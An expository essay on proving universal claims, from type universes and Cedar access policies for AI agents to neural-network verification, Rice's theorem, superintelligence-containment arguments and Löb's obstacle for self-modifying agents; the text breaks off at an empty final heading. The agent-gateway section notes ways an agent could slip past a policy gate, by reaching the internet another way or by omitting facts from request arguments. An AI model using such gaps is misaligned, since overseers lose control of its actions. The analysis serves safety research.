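In a proof assistant with a type of all types, one can prove a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof assistant would therefore accept a proof that no command deletes a protected file, however the specifier had defined the commands.

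Lean and Rocq avoid the paradox with a hierarchy of universes. Type 0 contains ordinary types such as File and Command. Type 0 is a member of Type 1, Type 1 is a member of Type 2, and so on. The type of all well-orderings of types in Type 0 belongs to Type 1, so it is not one of the types whose orderings it collects, and step 3 fails. Similarly, a quantifier over Type 0 leaves out Type 0 itself, and no single quantifier ranges over the types in every universe.

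Many theorems hold on every rung. Reversing a list twice gives back the original list, whether it is a list of files or of types. Proving this again for each universe would be tedious, so Lean allows theorems with a variable for the level:

theorem twice.{u} (α : Type u) (xs : List α) : reverse (reverse xs) = xs.

Under universe polymorphism, each use of the theorem replaces u with a particular level. The level variable can be bound only at the front of a theorem, so a formula cannot contain "if this holds at every level, then …" as a part. The theorem therefore works as a schema, with Russell's "any" rather than his "all". Rocq users can usually write Type without a level number. The software records which levels must lie below which others and reports an error if these requirements form a loop.

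Isabelle/HOL, another widely used proof assistant, has no such hierarchy of universes. Its version of the theorem about lists contains a type variable, 'a, which the user may replace with any type. The variable is general over the theorem as a whole, but a quantifier inside a formula can't range over types. Lean has the same restriction for universe levels, though it does allow quantifiers inside a formula to range over the types in a given universe.

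The two systems also treat empty domains differently. Every type in Isabelle/HOL has at least one member, so "every command is safe" implies "some command is safe". Lean permits empty types. If the specifier had defined commands using only the third form, "c then d", no commands would exist, because building one would require two others. Lean would accept that definition, and every statement of the form "all commands are …" would be provable. Isabelle would reject it, although a user can still make such a statement true of nothing there by using an empty set or a contradictory condition.

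### Induction and symbolic solving

The specifier can prove the rule about protected files for infinitely many commands by induction on how commands are built. She shows that the rule holds for "write" and "delete", and that if it holds for commands c and d, it also holds for "c then d".

The last case fails at first. After c has run, f is present, but nothing guarantees that f is still protected, so the assumption about d doesn't apply. She can repair the proof by proving the stronger claim that f is both present and protected after every command. This works for the three forms above because none of them changes which files are protected.

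Suppose she later adds a fourth form, "unprotect f". Both the stronger claim and the original one are now false, because "unprotect f then delete f" deletes a file that was protected at the start. "Unprotect" deletes nothing on its own, so testing the basic commands one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Symbolic solving replaces the proof by cases with a search for a counterexample. A solver treats the claim's variables as unknowns and uses rules of logic and algebra to look for values that make the claim false. If it shows that none exist, the claim holds for every member of the domain. Some tools search only up to a size that the user sets. Alloy, for example, can check a rule for every system with at most five files and five users. Even if it finds no counterexample, a system with six files may still break the rule.

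Cedar, a language for access rules from Amazon Web Services (AWS), was designed for this kind of analysis. It has no loops, so software can translate each policy into a formula. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example in which a shop changes its rule for bulk discounts. Let q be the number of items in an order, and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product. The old rule permits a discount if

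q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L,

and the new rule permits one if

q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200).

The extra condition makes the new discount rule more permissive than the old one, although it looks like a restriction. To compare the rules, the software searches for an order on which they disagree. If the items are not limited edition, both rules require only a quantity of at least 50. If they are, the old rule refuses the discount, but the new one grants it for quantities between 50 and 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items therefore gets the discount only under the new rule. Quantities are 64-bit integers, so there are too many to try individually, but the comparison requires only these two short cases.

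### Access rules for AI agents

AWS now uses Cedar to limit what AI agents can do. When a language model tries to use a tool, such as one that issues refunds, a gateway blocks the call unless a policy permits it. AWS made the service generally available in March 2026, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

The domain of "every request" comes from a schema, which lists the available actions and the type of each argument. Software generates the schema from the tools' descriptions. An administrator can then write a rule in English, which a language model translates into Cedar. The software checks that the translated policy refers only to tools and arguments in the schema, and searches it for logical errors. For example, a policy that permits refunds only to customers whose tier is both Gold and Platinum permits no refunds, and one that permits discounts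 on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100 permits every discount.

Two policies can also be reasonable separately but conflict with each other. If one permits refunds under $100 to Gold customers and another forbids refunds under $500 to Gold and Platinum customers, the permission has no effect, because prohibitions always override permissions in Cedar. AWS claims that checking for such problems makes the translations significantly more accurate, though it gives no measurements. The checks can't detect a well-formed rule with the wrong limit, such as $1,000 where the administrator meant $100.

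Even a correct analysis covers only well-typed requests that go through the gateway. An agent with another way to reach the internet can act outside this domain. The policy also doesn't cover what a tool does after a call is permitted, so a tool described only as looking up orders could also delete them.

The arguments in a request can also be wrong. A customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model can't alter, but the model supplies the quantity and the product types. If it leaves "limited edition" off the list of product types, the old discount rule permits the request even though the order contains a limited-edition item. The request as written satisfies the rule, so something else has to check that it describes the order correctly.

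AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (June 2026) announced checks on content passing through the gateway. The checks are meant to help detect sensitive data and hidden malicious instructions, which is a weaker guarantee than a proof about every request.

### Bounding a whole region at once

A neural network that controls a machine takes numbers as inputs, and a specification may cover every combination within certain limits. Suppose a small network reads a distance x between 0 and 1 and sets a motor's speed to

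max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1).

The claim is that the speed never exceeds 0.8. There are infinitely many values of x, but a verifier can bound the two terms over the whole interval. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the speed is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is too loose, because it combines the largest value of the first term with the smallest value of the second, and no single x produces both. Splitting the interval tightens the bound:

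| x | First term | Second term | Speed is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.75 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |

The three parts cover the whole interval, so the claim is true for every x in it. The verifier did not have to find the actual maximum, which is 0.5. With several inputs, the intervals become boxes, and the best current tools bound and split them in more refined ways.

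One of the best-known tests of such methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible advisory. The network gives the advisory with the lowest output. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published ten properties to check. One applies when the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the aircraft being advised flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. It requires the output for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500. The limits on distance and speed, together with the maximum range of each input, define a box in five dimensions.

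Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now solve all 186 combinations of network and property, each within a 116-second limit. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

α,β-CROWN won the competition's main track by solving 3,164 of its 3,373 problems. The second-place tool solved 3,108, and its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so verification can work on a large network.

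Other problems remain hard. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of a group of 60 problems about whether a small change to the pixels of a given image can alter its classification. The organisers had deliberately included 18 that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Each of these proofs covers only a box around one image, so it doesn't show that the network classifies images outside that box consistently.

Choosing the box is harder for text. Another group of problems represents each sentence as a point in 30 dimensions and draws the smallest box around the points for various rewordings of it. The network must classify every point in the box the same way. According to both leading tools, it does so for 418 of 1,080 boxes and fails for 662. But a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence, so a failure may be harmless. A rewording that nobody generated may also lie outside the box, where the proof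 doesn't apply.

The tools can also be wrong. The competition accepts a report that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT reported success on all 200 problems about vision transformers, a type of image classifier, while α,β-CROWN reported success on 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. But the judges penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems, so its 200 results are weaker evidence than 200 independently checked proofs would be. A separate set of problems contains hidden counterexamples to catch such errors, and even α,β-CROWN received one penalty there.

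Many verification methods treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds its results. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the problem, because a property may hold inside the stated box and fail just outside it. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. From 2026, the input must lie exactly within the limits. If the output violates the property only when the judges allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example can't refute another tool's proof. Results very close to the limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

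### Proofs about a small transformer

Such verification usually treats a network's internal workings as numbers to bound. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes proofs of its performance shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, networks of the kind used in language models, to find the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the networks got 99.92% of them right on average.

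Their goal was to prove a lower bound on this accuracy. They first proved, for every network M with the same design,

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M),

where C is a program that computes a number from the network's weights. Running C on a particular network then gives a bound for that network. The theorem therefore has two domains, all settings of the weights and all 16,777,216 inputs.

The simplest choice of C runs the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. To reduce the work, the researchers examined how the networks solve the task. They found that a network gives much more weight to larger numbers and copies the number with the most weight. The order of the inputs hardly matters.

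They also proved that C need not examine every input. The network is right on a sequence if it is right on every simpler sequence that uses only the original's numbers, keeps its largest and last numbers, and contains at most three different numbers. C can therefore use about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer, and still prove an average accuracy of at least 95.31%. This bound allows about 787,000 wrong answers per network, although the networks actually make about 13,000.

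Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds. The best proof with about 2²¹ operations gave a bound of 70.2%, and some approximations that needed little computation gave bounds close to zero. The team tried 102 strategies, and the bounds tended to be better when the simplified description matched the network more closely.

The main obstacle was small errors that the researchers could not explain. If they approximated several parts of a network separately, the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The error bound was then orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the bound on accuracy became useless. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the method will be hard to extend to networks with many layers.

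Wu and colleagues (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that learn the multiplication tables of mathematical groups. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites that work and a 2025 study by Jaburi and colleagues, and treats the method as a way to grade explanations of networks. A good explanation should yield a tight bound with a short proof. This is useful for research on small networks, but a bound on average accuracy is not a guarantee about every input.

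### Correct proofs about the wrong domain

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs in which several servers keep copies of the same data. In more than eight months of searching, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the layer connecting the verified code to the network and the operating system, three were in the verification tools and two were in the specifications.

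Many of the eleven came from a domain that was too small. Chapar's algorithm relied on each message between servers arriving exactly once. The real servers used a network protocol that can lose or duplicate messages, so they could receive sequences of messages that the theorem didn't cover. After one duplicate, a user could read the reply to a request and then find older text in place of the request. In Verdi, verified code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't account for the limited memory for nested function calls.

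IronFleet's specification had a different gap. It didn't require the servers to carry out a repeated request only once. The program did filter out repeats, but it still passed verification after the researchers turned the filter off by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers said they had known about the missing requirement and did not regard it as part of the property they had set out to prove. A more alarming bug was in the software that ran the verification, which reported success if the proving program crashed, even when the program being verified asserted a falsehood.

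For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of reports on four unverified systems. Those systems are larger and have far more users, so the comparison doesn't directly measure the benefit of verification. But it is consistent with the view that a proof protects the part of a program it covers.

Csmith, a tool that Xuejun Yang and colleagues described in 2011, generates random C programs and compares the results from different compilers, which translate programs into processor instructions. It found more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 11 in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof. The CompCert bugs were outside what the proof covered. Some were in an early stage of translation that the proof didn't yet include. Others involved an instruction with an offset of −44,432, although that instruction only has room for offsets from −32,768 to 32,767.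 CompCert's formal model of the processor had no such limit, so its domain of instructions included some that don't exist. After CompCert's developers fixed the bugs, Yang's group used about six years of processor time to look for further mistranslations and found none.

The specification error in Chapar was a test that could never fail. A client program checked that a post was not empty after already confirming that it contained the word "Uploaded". It should have checked the post's photo instead.

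Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM studied tests of this kind in model checking for computer chips. A typical requirement, that every request eventually receives a reply, is vacuously true if a mistake in the model prevents requests from ever occurring. The researchers reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of its surroundings.

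Their remedy, which resembles the placeholder test for theorems, is to replace part of the formula with something false and run the check again. "Every request eventually receives a reply" becomes "every request is followed by something impossible", which is true only if there are no requests. If the altered formula fails, the model checker can show the user a run that contains a request and its reply.

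Fonseca's team altered the program instead of the formula. Their tool disables parts of a program at random and verifies it again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require the disabled part. For three functions in IronFleet, the tool needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to rediscover the missing rule about repeated requests. It could do so only because the programmers had written a filter for such requests; without one, the tool would have had nothing to disable.

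## What an algorithm can decide about all programs and all inputs

Software can translate every Cedar policy into a formula because the language has no loops. But computability theory shows that no verifier can accept every possible program and always answer correctly. People often confuse this result with the much stronger, unproved claim that no individual advanced AI system can be proved safe.

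The two claims have different quantifiers. Let p₀ be one program, and suppose that the only thing it must not do is press a red button. "p₀ never presses the button" ranges over inputs:

∀i Safe(p₀, i).

The claim that a universal verifier exists also ranges over programs:

∃V ∀p (V(p) = yes ↔ ∀i Safe(p, i)),

where V is an algorithm that always finishes and answers yes or no. If we exchange ∃V and ∀p, so that each program may have its own verifier, the claim becomes trivially true. For any program, either the algorithm that always answers yes or the one that always answers no is right about it, although we may not know which. So it makes no sense to call the safety of a single program undecidable. Only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable.

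### Why no verifier is right about every program

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that contains a copy of the verifier V. The program runs V on its own code, which a program can always obtain by a standard technique. If V answers that the program is safe, the program presses the button, and if V answers that it is unsafe, the program stops without pressing anything, so V is wrong in both cases.

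Few engineers would write such a program on purpose, but a different proof shows that the difficulty doesn't depend on programs that contradict their verifier. It starts from Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually halts on w.

1. Take any M and w.
2. Write a program P that ignores its own input, runs M on w with M's outputs disconnected, and then presses the button.
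3. If M halts on w, P goes on to press the button. If M runs forever, P never reaches that instruction.
4. V(P) is therefore yes exactly when M never halts on w, so V would solve the halting problem.

(The disconnected outputs matter, because M might otherwise press the button itself before halting.)

The argument does not depend on the button, and Henry Gordon Rice generalised it in 1953. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on which output, if any, the program returns for each input. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. To prove it, suppose that a program that never returns anything lacks the property, and choose some program q that has it. Let P run M on w and then do whatever q does. If M halts on w, P behaves like q, and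 if M does not halt, P never returns anything. Deciding whether P has the property would therefore decide whether M halts on w. If the program that never returns anything has the property, we choose a q that lacks it instead.

In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk (2016) applies the theorem to policies. He defines a standard of behaviour as a set of good histories, and requires that some histories are bad and that an agent with a good history always has a good action available. Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every policy whether it always chooses good actions.

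Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an instruction that presses the button. A computer can easily check this. A program with no such instruction and no other way to reach the button is safe on every input. A verifier can use this test to avoid the theorem if it is allowed to reject some safe programs, such as one that contains the instruction but never runs it.

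### Containing a superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) used the halting reduction to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than any human. They model the agent as a program R whose input D is the state of the world. A function Harm(R, D) must decide whether running R on D would harm humans, and a controller must let R run on D if and only if it would not.

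The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then carries out a procedure that harms humans. HaltHarm does harm exactly when T halts on I, so no algorithm can compute Harm for every program and input. To apply this result to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent agent could simulate any Turing machine and that the state of the world could include any input for one. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem.

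HaltHarm is a single program, and it is easy to show that it is unsafe on some inputs, because it does harm whenever T halts immediately. But no algorithm can sort all of its inputs into harmful and harmless ones. An operator who doesn't need to run HaltHarm can leave it switched off.

The controller that Alfonseca and colleagues define must also block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller could instead allow a run only if it finds a proof within an hour that the run is harmless. If its axioms are true, it never allows a harmful run, though it blocks some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that the best case in practice is an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". The theorem does imply that every controller makes some mistakes or sometimes fails to answer, but all of the mistakes can be needless refusals. Computability theory doesn't determine how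 many useful actions such a controller would refuse.

### One run can refute "never"

If p₀ presses the button at step 97, a single run of 97 steps refutes the claim that it never does. If it hasn't pressed the button after a billion steps, it may do so at the next one. Claims about programs differ in what a finite run can establish:

| Claim | Can a finite run confirm it? | Can a finite run refute it? |
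|---|---|---|
| On input w, the program eventually presses the button | yes | no |
| On input w, the program never presses the button | no | yes |
| The program returns an action for every history | no | no |

A computer can list all the programs that press the button on some input. It runs the first program for one step on the first input, then the first two programs for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on, and prints the name of every program that presses the button during these runs. Each such program eventually appears. No computer can list all the programs that never press the button. If one could, we could run both lists side by side and wait for any given program to appear on one of them, which would give us a universal verifier, and no universal verifier can exist.

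This limits what a fixed set of axioms can prove. A computer can go through all the proofs from those axioms and print each theorem of the form "program p never presses the button". If the axioms prove only true claims of this kind, the list must omit some program that never presses the button. This is a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Which programs are missing depends on the axioms, and stronger axioms can cover some of them.

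Testing on many inputs has the same weakness as running for many steps. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a system that is tested on inputs 0 to t at stage t. At every stage, the system answers those inputs correctly and all later ones wrongly. Before the next stage, it changes just enough to answer the new input correctly, so it passes every test but is never safe.

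He then claims that any verifier that finishes in finite time can inspect only a bounded part of a system's behaviour, and so has a blind spot of this kind. This is true of a verifier that only observes the system running, but one that analyses the code can cover infinitely many inputs in a finite proof, as the induction over file commands did.

If we know the longest that programs of a given kind can run before halting, we can confirm that one never halts by running it past that limit. For Turing machines with two symbols and five states that start on a blank tape, the limit is 47,176,870 steps. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, this was only the longest run known, and about 40 machines remained unresolved. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024 with a proof checked in Coq, so anyone can now decide whether such a machine halts by running it for that many steps. For six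 states the limit is above 10³⁶⁵³⁴, and no algorithm can compute the limit for every number of states.

### Policies that always return an action

A robot is of little use if its controller never chooses an action, so a specifier may want to quantify over all policies that always return one. Jilk's definition of an agent leaves open whether every history leads to an action. As the table indicates, nobody can check whether a policy always returns an action by running its program. No computer can produce a complete list of the computable policies that do.

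Suppose a computer could produce such a list, with a program for each policy: p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. We can number the possible histories h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and arrange the four commands in a circle (north, east, south, west, and back to north). We can then define a policy d. To choose an action for history hₙ, d generates the list as far as pₙ, runs pₙ on hₙ, and returns the command that follows pₙ's output in the circle.

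Because each pₙ always returns an action, d does too, and d's definition is itself a program. So d should be on the list. But it differs from each pₙ at hₙ, so the list is incomplete.

Unlike for the infinite plans, a complete list of these policies exists mathematically, because programs are finite texts. But no program can pick out the texts that belong on it.

If every program in a programming language is certain to finish, and a computer can recognise and run those programs, the language therefore can't express every computable policy that always finishes. Nobody may need the policies it leaves out, but a specification about "all policies expressible in this language" still covers fewer policies than one about "all policies that always return an action". A verifier can list all the policies covered by the first specification, but not all those covered by the second.

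### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no algorithm can verify every AI, and propose restricting the systems instead. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always finishes. If its input has L bits, a verifier could in principle run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and use a computable judge function to approve or reject each output. They also suggest placing the judge between the network and the outside world, so that an approved default replaces any output it rejects. They acknowledge that the main difficulty in practice would be defining the judge.

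Loops can remove the guarantee that the system halts. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time until it produces a special token that marks the end. Nothing ensures that it ever produces this token, so developers set a maximum length. An agent that calls the model repeatedly adds an outer loop, which needs its own limit. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the article, proposes a global step counter or a final state that the system can't leave.

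They go on to claim that guaranteed halting makes other properties of the system decidable, including alignment. This doesn't follow from halting alone. Take any M and w, and let Q be a program that receives a number n, runs M on w for n steps, and presses the button if M has halted by then. Q halts on every input, but it is safe on all inputs exactly when M never halts on w. A verifier that could decide safety on all inputs for every program that always halts would therefore solve the halting problem.

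The argument of Melo and colleagues works if the number of inputs is finite as well, as it is for their network. A fixed amount of memory is also enough, even if the system runs forever. A system with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and a model checker can search the graph of states as it did for the robots in the corridor.

Being able to check every case in principle is often no help. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and produces exactly ten of them. The number of possible outputs is

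50,000¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁴⁶,

or about 10⁴⁷. That is roughly a thousand times Gumbau Mezquita's figure for the number of chess positions. A computer that checked a billion outputs per second would need about 3 × 10³⁰ years. If the requirement is about how the model responds to prompts, the verifier has to cover the prompts instead, and there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

There are too many cases to try one at a time, but a proof can cover many cases together, as the bounds on regions of a network's inputs do. For example, if the developers remove every token that contains a digit from the vocabulary, no output of any length can contain a digit, though the model could still spell out a door code in words. Checking this takes one pass through 50,000 tokens. So the size of a finite domain is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a universal claim about it.

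### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a verifier can decide whether a fixed finite structure (also called a model) is safe. But he argues that an AI that modifies itself may move to a different finite configuration, so he asks for a guarantee that covers all finite structures. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no computer can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure if the vocabulary includes at least one relation between two objects, such as "is connected to".

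The proof again starts from the halting problem. For a machine M and an input, one writes a sentence φ that describes a complete run. According to φ, times and tape cells come in a definite order, the machine starts with the input on its tape, each moment follows from the previous one by M's rules, and at some time M halts. If M does halt, the record of its run is a finite structure in which φ is true. If M never halts, φ is false in every finite structure. (It could be true in an infinite one, where M might halt at a nonstandard time, but in a finite ordering counting from the start reaches every time.)

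So "not φ" is true in all finite structures exactly when M never halts. If a computer could list all the sentences true in every finite structure, it could also list the machines that never halt, which is impossible. The restriction to finite structures makes the problem harder, because the completeness theorem does allow a computer to list the sentences true in all structures, finite and infinite.

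The theorem is correct, but it is a weak reply to Melo and colleagues. If an AI's code and data fit in a fixed memory, rewriting the code is a step from one state to another, and the finite graph of states already includes every version of the code. That graph is not enough if the system can acquire more memory. Even then, if the system's size has an upper limit, there are finitely many structures to check, though probably far too many to check in practice.

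A particular sentence can still have a proof that covers every finite structure, whatever its size. For example, the theorem that no command deletes a protected file holds for any number of files. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for every sentence, just as Rice's theorem rules out one that gives the right answer for every program. The designer of one system may be able to prove the one or few safety requirements it has.

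### From "no general verifier" to "no certifiable AI"

Gumbau Mezquita draws a much stronger conclusion, that only narrow AI can have a lasting certificate of safety. One of his premises about logic is mistaken. He writes that first-order logic does not contain Peano arithmetic, because first-order axioms allow nonstandard numbers. But Peano arithmetic usually means first-order arithmetic with the induction schema, and that theory has nonstandard models itself. First-order axioms can express a theory about the natural numbers even though they cannot single them out.

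The error matters for a dilemma he poses, in which a designer must choose between a first-order framework too weak for reasoning about AI and a second-order one without a complete proof system. But designers can reason about programs in first-order arithmetic. Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies there too, so some true claims about programs can't be proved from the axioms, but the safety of any given AI isn't necessarily one of them.

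In his main argument, Gumbau Mezquita represents self-modification as a computable rule that turns the code of one version into the code of the next. For a broad class of such rules, he uses Rice's theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. He infers that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. A lasting safety certificate would then be available only once the system's behaviour stops changing, which he takes never to happen in a general AI.

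A small example shows that the inference fails. Suppose each version of a system takes a number and returns a number. A version is safe if it returns a nonzero number for every input. To produce the next version, the update rule runs the current one on input 0. If the answer is even, the next version adds 2 to every answer the current one gives. If the answer is odd, the next version always returns 0. If that run never finishes, the next version never returns anything.

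This rule satisfies the conditions of the theorem. Yet if the first version always returns 2, the next always returns 4, the one after that 6, and so on. The system never stops changing, and a short induction proves that every version is safe. If we know that a version is safe, we can also predict the effect of an update on it by running that version on input 0 and checking whether the answer is even. The theorem still holds because its undecidable cases include programs that may never return anything, and those are not known to be safe.

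The example is nothing like a general AI, whose updates might be too complicated to prove anything about. Showing that would require evidence about the updates themselves, which Rice's theorem doesn't provide.

### Choosing a program that has a proof

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, makes the general reply that developers do not have to run arbitrary programs and can choose one whose behaviour they can reason about. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. The response compares this with mathematics, where no procedure settles every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

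Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They argue that verifying restricted classes of programs can't help with superintelligence, because hard problems such as epidemics and climate change call for a system that can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* reaches a similar conclusion, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. CSER answers that a system can be very capable without running arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper, for example, could in principle carry out any program, but people choose which calculations to do.

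CSER has the stronger argument on computability. A system that can run any program can still check a program before running it. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that gives 100% guarantees of security for every program. *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey by Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), goes further and concludes that results such as Rice's theorem rule out such guarantees altogether, though it notes that some impossibility theorems have implicit assumptions that limit their application.

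*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) gives a separate reason to doubt that any proof provides certainty. A proof is only as trustworthy as the verifier that checked it, and that verifier needs checking in turn, and so on without end. The verification software that reported success after its proving program had crashed is an example of an unreliable verifier. Gumbau Mezquita argues that the regress is worse for AI, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI. That argument doesn't apply to proof checkers, because a small, fixed program can check a proof about a system far more complex than itself, if someone can find the proof.

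Finding a proof may be the hard part. Jilk accepts that a person could prove a particular agent safe, and notes that an agent that never acts is an easy case. He expects a useful agent to be very hard to prove safe, since the proof must cover everything the agent might learn from any history of inputs, and developers need a new proof whenever they change the code. CSER likewise warns that complex programs can have unintended consequences even when they are predictable in principle. Training also selects a neural network's weights for performance, not for ease of proof. Even for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the shorter proofs gave much weaker guarantees than testing every input. A system that rewrites its own code would have to find the new proofs itself, and would also face Löb's theorem, which limits what a theory can prove about its own reliability.

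## Proving a claim about every action of a successor agent

Suppose a kitchen robot can write the program for its replacement, but should do so only if nothing the replacement does will start a fire. The replacement may learn things the old robot doesn't know and choose actions the old robot can't predict. The old robot therefore can't check those actions one at a time and has to prove, for all of them at once, that none will start a fire.

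Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) lists as a draft. Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes tiling agents as agents that will approve building very similar agents with similar goals. Each generation repeats the pattern, like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such agents leads to a difficulty related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

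### The parent's argument

The old robot is the parent and the new one is the successor. Both reason in the same theory T, which contains first-order arithmetic and a description of the kitchen. □φ means "T proves φ", and G is the goal that the kitchen doesn't burn down. For simplicity, the successor acts only once. It takes an action a only if it has found a proof in T that a achieves G. If it finds no such proof for any action, it shuts down, which the parent already knows to be safe. Let A be the set of the successor's actions other than shutting down. The parent would like to argue as follows.

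1. The successor acts only on a proof: ∀a ∈ A (Does(a) → □(Does(a) → G)).
2. What T proves about these actions is true: ∀a ∈ A (□(Does(a) → G) → (Does(a) → G)).
3. So every action the successor takes achieves the goal: ∀a ∈ A (Does(a) → G).

The parent can establish line 1 by inspecting the successor's design, without knowing which action the successor will choose. For example, it might find that the program sends a command only after a proof checker has accepted the proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the parent can choose a program that is easy to inspect.

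The parent has to prove line 2 in T, but Löb's theorem prevents this, even though the parent itself relies on T.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. In other words, T can prove "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" only for sentences φ that it can prove anyway. The proof needs three facts about provability, which hold for first-order arithmetic and the usual theories that extend it:

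- (a) If T proves φ, then T also proves □φ, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can reproduce.
- (b) T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ.
- (c) T proves □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a technique of Gödel's for constructing sentences that refer to themselves. For any φ there is a sentence ψ such that T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

So ψ is equivalent to "if T proves this very sentence, then φ". Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

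1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), which is one half of the equivalence.
2. By (a), T proves that it can prove line 1. Using (b) twice, T then proves □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By (c), T proves □ψ → □□ψ. Together with line 2, this gives □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
5. Line 4 is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves ψ.
6. By (a), T proves □ψ, and by line 4 it proves φ.

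If φ is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. That formula amounts to the claim that T is consistent, so this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

If T proved line 2 of the parent's argument, it would also prove each instance of line 2. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove Does(a) → G for every a in A, including pouring oil on a lit burner. If the successor found the proof for pouring the oil first, it would pour the oil, and T would have proved something false.

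The parent can still approve a successor if it can prove Does(a) → G for each action a without appealing to the successor's proofs, because it then doesn't need line 2. Löb's theorem blocks approval when the parent has to rely on reasoning it hasn't yet done, which is the case that matters most for self-improvement.

### Each instance and the general claim

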